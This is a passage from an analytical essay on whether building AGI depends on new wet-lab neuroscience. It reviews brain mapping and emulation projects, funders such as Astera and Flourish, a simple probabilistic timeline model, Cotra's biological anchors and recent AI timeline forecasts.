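Attempts to turn the map into a working worm have had the same trouble. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but doesn't yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature. Its makers lack measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, so they have borrowed values from other animals. The best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once, partly because the worm's head moves too quickly for the microscope to track the cells.

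The fly's map became useful sooner. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model with all the connections in the female fly's brain and a very simple formula for each neuron, without measuring how strong each synapse was. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that matched real flies reasonably well. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a test in which the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, and concludes that the wiring largely determines what the model does. That's encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn function from a map, but feeding and grooming are simple reactions. The researchers also silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and their fly had no body and couldn't learn.

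The best models of mouse visual cortex are built from recordings of neural activity rather than from wiring. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded from about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. They trained an artificial network on eight of the mice, then used a small amount of new data to adjust it to others. They measured its accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual responses, scaled so that 1 is the best any model could do given how much neurons' responses vary from one viewing to the next. On the MICrONS mouse, models adapted from the shared network scored 0.58 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained on a single recording session.

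Squaring those correlations shows that the models capture roughly a third to a little over half of the predictable variation. This is impressive for a living brain, and the same network could also predict a neuron's anatomical type. But it consists of convolutional layers and an LSTM, both standard parts of AI, and Wang and colleagues found that most of its improvement over earlier models came from more data. A builder who wants to know how a mouse sees now has to explain the model as well as the mouse's brain, though the model is much easier to experiment on.

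### Emulating a whole brain

Hanson argued that someone could copy a brain without explaining it, but they would still have to measure it. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues updated in 2025. Both versions distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce it by the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

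The roadmap predicted that microscopes would need only modestly better resolution, scanning would need far more automation, and working out how neurons behave from their structure would need a major research effort. Seventeen years later, microscopes can image synapses and AI has automated much of the tracing, but nobody can reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues still list as an unsolved problem.

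An alternative is to record what every neuron does while the animal is alive. Researchers can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Catching every signal in a mouse's brain would take about 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain would take 17 trillion. No one has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mammals the obstacles are physical, since light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they propose learning how structure relates to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, then applying that to larger brains. That might work, but only if the same rules hold in flies, mice and people.

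Computing power is a smaller problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers mostly guessed at the wiring, working from a scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

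Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish brain in three to eight years, if someone spends about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might cost a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons describes these as optimistic guesses that depend on success with the smaller animals. The costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it until the end of the century. The emulations would combine data from many individuals and would not have any particular person's memories.

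If emulation were the only way to reach AGI, AGI would have to wait for laboratory work and for instruments that don't exist, as Allen and Greaves thought. This is the clearest case in which wet-lab neuroscience would delay AGI.

### Two projects that promised a brain

Schons's dates look better founded than those of earlier attempts, though the earlier dates had little basis. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain project, said in a public talk that his team could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, with some 37 million synapses. This met Blue Brain's first goal, which was to simulate a column of cortex a third of that size. But the researchers had measured only a small sample of the cells and connections, and used rules to fill in the rest. The simulation reproduced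 several patterns of activity seen in laboratory slices of brain tissue, but it did not reproduce any of a rat's behavior. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

The Human Brain Project was far larger. The European Union chose Markram's proposal in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and simulating the human brain was its best-known aim. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised the project's narrow approach and its management in an open letter, and new leaders broadened its goals. By the time it ended in 2023, the project had spent about €600 million. It hadn't simulated a human brain cell by cell, but it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, a shared data service and models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations.

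The two simulation projects had plenty of computing power and more money than almost any others in neuroscience, but they lacked data to put into the simulation and agreement about what to do with it once it ran. The mapping projects had a more limited aim, and everyone could tell when they had finished. They produced their maps, though years late. A reader could reasonably add several years to a forecast about mapping a brain, and be much more sceptical of one about building a working simulation.

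### Astera and Flourish

The newest funders hope to learn from the brain without copying all of it. The Astera Institute, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI and at least $600 million to neuroscience. The neuroscience budget alone is about what the Human Brain Project spent in ten years. It would pay for several mouse maps at Schons's prices, but not even one at Wellcome's.

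Flourish, the company behind Reardon's search for the brain's core algorithm, has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Bezos contributed about a fifth of the money, putting in $50 million after reading a two-page proposal and then nearly doubling it. The company says a server graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it wants to reduce that.

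Steven Levy's *WIRED* report describes a company's plan for AI researchers and neuroscientists to work side by side. The neuroscientists will run their own wet-lab experiments to look for useful facts about the brain's architecture, and the company will sell the models it develops along the way. Levy also reports that the founders are convinced a well-funded team of experts will find a way to build what they want, but they haven't found one yet, so the company can't give a meaningful date for when it will succeed. Its plan to sell models before it has the brain's algorithm suggests that the founders don't think useful AI has to wait for the algorithm.

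Stanford University announced a more definite schedule in November 2026. Its researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a digital twin of the human brain, so the data won't be complete until about 2031 even if all goes well. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful.

### What AI can hurry

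AI has already made brain mapping much faster, as the fall in labor from 5,000 person-years to 44 shows, and PATHFINDER may speed it up again. AI saves the most time on tasks that consist of looking at images. In Wellcome's schedule, proofreading takes 7 to 15 years and machine tracing another two, and better AI could shorten each to months.

The imaging would still take five years, but buying ten times as many microscopes would cut that to six months. One tape-collecting machine of the kind used for flies and mice would need more than eight years to slice a mouse's brain, so a project in a hurry would divide the brain into blocks and buy ten machines to slice them at the same time. A map is therefore a fairly good candidate for speeding up, because researchers already know what has to be done and can do much of it in parallel.

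Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. The MICrONS mouse was 75 days old when recording began, and more computing power could not have shortened that time. Testing whether a change in a synapse lasts three months takes three months. Marblestone thinks some of the brain's training signals switch on at particular ages. Testing this properly means following animals as they develop, which takes weeks in a mouse and years in a monkey. Many experiments also depend on the result of the one before, so extra laboratories don't speed them up much.

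Suppose a ten-year research programme spends six years on analysis and planning and four on raising, training, recording from and dissecting animals. If AI did the analysis and planning instantly, the programme would still take four years, making it only two and a half times as fast. Schons makes a similar argument about emulation, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Some are limited by the speed of chemical reactions, and others require manual skills that take years to learn.

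AI could also reduce the number of experiments. Wang and colleagues can run as many videos as they like through their model of a mouse's visual cortex, long after the mouse has died, and save live animals for the most informative tests. An AI that chose experiments as well as the best models in *TasteVal* might find in one year what would otherwise take two. But the visual cortex model is reliable only for questions similar to those it was trained on, and so far it covers vision, not drives, development or learning.

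The AI that speeds up neuroscience also speeds up AI research, so faster neuroscience matters less for the date of AGI than it might seem. An AI researcher with an idea for a new learning rule can train a small network that evening, while a neuroscientist with the same idea may need a new strain of mouse, which takes months to breed. Better AI will put neuroscience further behind AI research unless it helps far more with tissue than with code.

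## Combining the evidence into a forecast

AGI will arrive by whichever route succeeds first. Suppose builders could reach it from scratch, without neuroscience, in eight years, with a new theory of the brain in twenty, or by emulating a brain in forty. It would arrive in eight years, and faster work on the theory would make no difference unless it saved more than twelve years. So neuroscience is the bottleneck only if every route that doesn't need it fails or takes longer than one that does.

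A simple model turns this into dates. All its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let p be the probability that AGI needs new wet-lab results. If it doesn't need them, give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each year, so that the chance of ten years passing without it is 0.85^10, or about 20%. If it does need them, assume that fifteen years of laboratory work must come first. The chance of AGI within ten years is then:

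(1 − p) × (1 − 0.85^10)

This comes to 72% if p is 0.1 and 40% if p is 0.5. The date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived also depends heavily on p. If AGI has the same 15% chance of arriving in each year after the laboratory work ends, that date is about 5 years away when p is 0.1 and 15.5 years when p is 0.5.

The 15% has to allow for everything else that could delay AGI, such as a shortage of chips or an algorithm that researchers could find by computer experiment but haven't yet. Discoveries about the brain could raise the figure even if AGI doesn't need them, which is how the speed claim fits into the model.

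### Which number matters most

The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years for other illustrative inputs.

| Yearly chance if AGI needs no new brain results | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 20% | 4% |
| 15% | 72% | 56% | 40% | 8% |
| 30% | 87% | 68% | 49% | 10% |

Raising p to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI from 72% to 40%, while cutting the yearly chance to 5% instead lowers it to 36%. Two people who agree about neuroscience can therefore disagree about AGI as much as two people who differ sharply about neuroscience.

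The forecast depends less on how long the laboratory work takes, especially for anyone who thinks new brain results are probably unnecessary. Any length over ten years gives the same ten-year forecast. Cutting the work from fifteen years to five raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 40% to 68% if p is 0.5, but only from 72% to 78% if p is 0.1. On average, each year cut from the work brings AGI forward by p years, or about five weeks when p is 0.1.

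### Revising p

Suppose that people said an ability needed brain science, and AI then acquired it without any. How far p should fall depends on how likely that success was under each view. If it had a 30% chance with the necessity claim true and an 80% chance with the claim false, someone who started at 50% calculates:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 27%

The chance of AGI within ten years then rises from 40% to 58%. Someone who started with p at 10% would end at 4%.

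Successes on different milestones are rarely independent, so repeating the calculation for each one would usually lower p too far. The same family of models, for example, went on to master the language, poetry and mathematics on DiCarlo's 2018 list. After the first success, the others were likely even if AGI does need brain science. Three successes, treated as independent, would reduce p from 50% to 5%. If each milestone after the first instead had an 80% chance of success with the claim true and a 95% chance with it false, p would fall only to 21%.

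The last abilities AI gains may also differ from the first, because engineers tend to solve problems that suit their methods before others. Someone who thinks AGI needs brain research only for continual learning would have expected AI to master mathematics without it. That person would have given that success an 80% chance whether or not AGI needs brain research, so it shouldn't change p. People who hold such a view can still make it testable by naming the ability and a date. If AI still lacked the ability on that date, the same illustrative figures would raise p from 50% to 78%.

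A surprising event isn't necessarily strong evidence about whether AGI has to wait for neuroscience. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. But if a forecaster would have given such a result a 7% chance if the necessity claim were false and a 5% chance if it were true, p falls only from 50% to 42%. Most of the surprise concerns how fast AI is improving, so it should change the yearly chance rather than p.

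Each year without AGI should also raise p. If p starts at 10% and the yearly chance is 15%, p would rise to 20% after five years without AGI and to 36% after ten. If the yearly chance is 5%, p would rise only to 16% after ten years, because a wait that long would be unsurprising anyway.

### The brain as a yardstick

The best-known forecast based on the brain hardly depends on how the brain works. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to Epoch AI, her method treats computing as a key bottleneck.

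Cotra's central estimate was that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. She assumed a transformative model would have about 300 trillion parameters and perform ten times as many operations a second as the brain, to allow for the state of AI designs in 2020. She was most uncertain about how long such a model would have to act before it could learn whether it had acted well. Her central estimates for training ran from 10^31 operations if that took seconds to 10^38 if it took years. She then weighted several comparisons.

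| How much computing the training would take | Weight |
|---|---|
| About as much as a brain does in one human lifetime, with an allowance for inefficiency | 5% |
| Enough for a large network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Enough for a model with about as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Enough for a large network that gets feedback within hours or days | 30% |
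| Enough for a large network that gets feedback after months or years | 15% |
| About as much as all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The last row is the part of Cotra's forecast closest to p. It covers every reason the methods of 2020 might fail even with as much computing as evolution used, only one of which is ignorance of the brain. Cotra thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. For this row she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century, a much longer delay than the fifteen years in the simple model.

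Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the mistake mainly to her estimate of growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her figure for algorithms relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, and she had said she spent the least time on that part. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Putting the measured rates into a 2023 successor to her model gives a forecast of AGI in 2030.

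The comparisons with the brain mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all of them except the one based on a neural network that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the result. A few more weeks spent studying the history of algorithms might have moved this forecast by a decade, whereas better measurements of the brain would have changed it little.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for inputs that should have been ranges. The simple model above has the same fault. Suppose AGI needs no new brain results and the yearly chance of building it is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 69%, but a forecaster who used the average, 17.5%, would get 85%.

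### If the algorithm is missing

Cotra gave the lifetime comparison so little weight partly because of an "efficient markets" argument. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about thirty years, does 10^24 operations, and that much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have paid that, or a hundred times more, yet none had trained a transformative model. She took this as evidence that training one requires more computing than that.

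In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes objects that nobody can run an algorithm before it has been discovered. He assumes for the sake of argument, though he says he doesn't exactly believe it, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks and that people will eventually discover it. In that case, companies' failure to build transformative AI would not be evidence of how much computing it takes.

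Byrnes also thinks it plausible (more than 25% likely, in his usage) that widely used industrial systems would follow the discovery in less than ten years and that training one would cost under $10 million. Rebuilding the software and chips around the new algorithm might take three to six years. For comparison, seven years separated AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, from GPT-2. Training could take only months. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used 10^23 operations in 14 days, so 10^24 would take 140 days at the same speed.

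Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* similarly argues that companies have already done the slow work of scaling up. If someone discovered a new approach in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. That would shorten the delay after a discovery, but it doesn't help predict when the discovery will happen.

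That is a serious problem for forecasts based on computing power. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way of setting limits on the date. But even the limit based on evolution holds only if a large enough training run can make up for missing ideas.

Byrnes's objection has less effect on p, because researchers might find a missing algorithm outside a laboratory. The probability p is the chance that AGI needs an undiscovered algorithm multiplied by the chance that, if so, only new experiments on tissue will reveal it. If these were 50% and 20%, again only as an illustration, p would be 10%. Forecasters who conclude that neuroscience must supply what is missing just because something is missing have left out the second probability.

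Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that Cotra's dates were too late because the first route to succeed determines when AGI arrives. If deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, he said, people would probably find something better before then. No such replacement has appeared so far, but he was right about the dates because deep learning has improved much faster than Cotra expected.

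### What newer models leave out

The leading forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't rely on comparisons with the brain. One of them, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group credits brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record, although the roboticist Hans Moravec, who helped pioneer them, predicted AGI for 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. It now thinks that AI's performance on benchmarks is better evidence. Its model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then adjusts for the supply of computing power and researchers and for AI's growing share of AI research.

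None of those inputs represents neuroscience. The forecasters haven't ruled out a missing ingredient, but they account for it by judgement, outside the model. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most of the proposed limits on current methods, but finds two, continual learning and data efficiency, "especially plausible". His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown flaws in the model. In 2025, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues were also unsure, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, how much of any further progress would depend on "fundamental research innovation" and how much on more computing. Most research of that kind happens on computers, so the category is much wider than brain research.

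These forecasts change in response to news about AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Their reasons were new test results, a revised version of METR's benchmark, and how good the latest models were.

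By August, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was November 2027, and he was 90% confident it would be reached by April 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's median was only about two years later, in January 2030, but he didn't reach 90% confidence until October 2070. The forty-year gap between Lifland's two dates leaves plenty of room for a missing discovery, though the forecasters don't say how much of it is meant to allow for one. Both forecasters assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

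In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase. Under the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect so soon had been less than 4%. The forecasters now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

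A forecast like that limits how high p can be. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 can't consistently think it more than 50% likely that AGI must wait for years of new laboratory work. But the models don't provide separate evidence for a low p, because they extrapolate from AI's progress so far and assume that it can continue. If the necessity claim were true, automated AI researchers would run out of useful computer experiments and have to wait for results from tissue, a delay that a model without a laboratory stage can't represent.

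### How recent forecasts have done

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

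Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually fast scenario, projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

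Forecasters erred in both directions. Overall progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd says he underestimated AI progress partly because it sped up in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly.

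Many of the missed forecasts have the same cause, a faster trend, so together they are much closer to one surprise than to a dozen. They are a good reason to raise the yearly chance in the simple model, but they are weaker evidence about p, because hardly any of them concerned the abilities for which brain research now looks most relevant.

### Four common errors

The most basic error is to treat understanding the brain and building a mind as the same job. Allen and Greaves didn't quite make this error, but their essay is easy to misread. According to AI Impacts, their separate argument against building AI from scratch was that AI was far from succeeding and didn't seem to be improving exponentially. Readers who remember only the demand for a deep understanding of cognition set p to 1 without any argument. They also overlook the separate argument, which later progress in AI has weakened more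 than any other part of the essay.

A new microscope is a reason to expect shorter laboratory work only if someone can name the question it will answer and explain why that question was holding up the work. In 1998 Bostrom calculated that the fastest supercomputers would match his lower estimate of the brain's processing power, 10^14 operations a second, between 2004 and 2008. He thought neuroscientists might by then know enough about the cortex to simulate groups of 1,000 neurons efficiently, which would be necessary on a machine of that speed. The computers arrived on time and many of the hoped-for instruments followed, but neuroscientists did not gain the knowledge they needed for such a simulation.

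Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that gave AI researchers two similar definitions. Their median date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines being able to do the same for every occupation. In the simple model, both p and the yearly chance depend on the definition. Someone who lowers p because AI has mastered mathematics, then adds learning from little data to the definition, has to estimate both again.

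Funding is also weak evidence about whether AGI needs neuroscience. Flourish raised $500 million, which shows that investors like the idea of finding the brain's core algorithm, but they might back it for cheaper computing even if AGI didn't need it. If the chance of such a large investment were 60% with the necessity claim true and 50% with it false, the investment would raise p only from 50% to 55%. The much larger sums that AI companies spend on data centres don't prove the claim false either.
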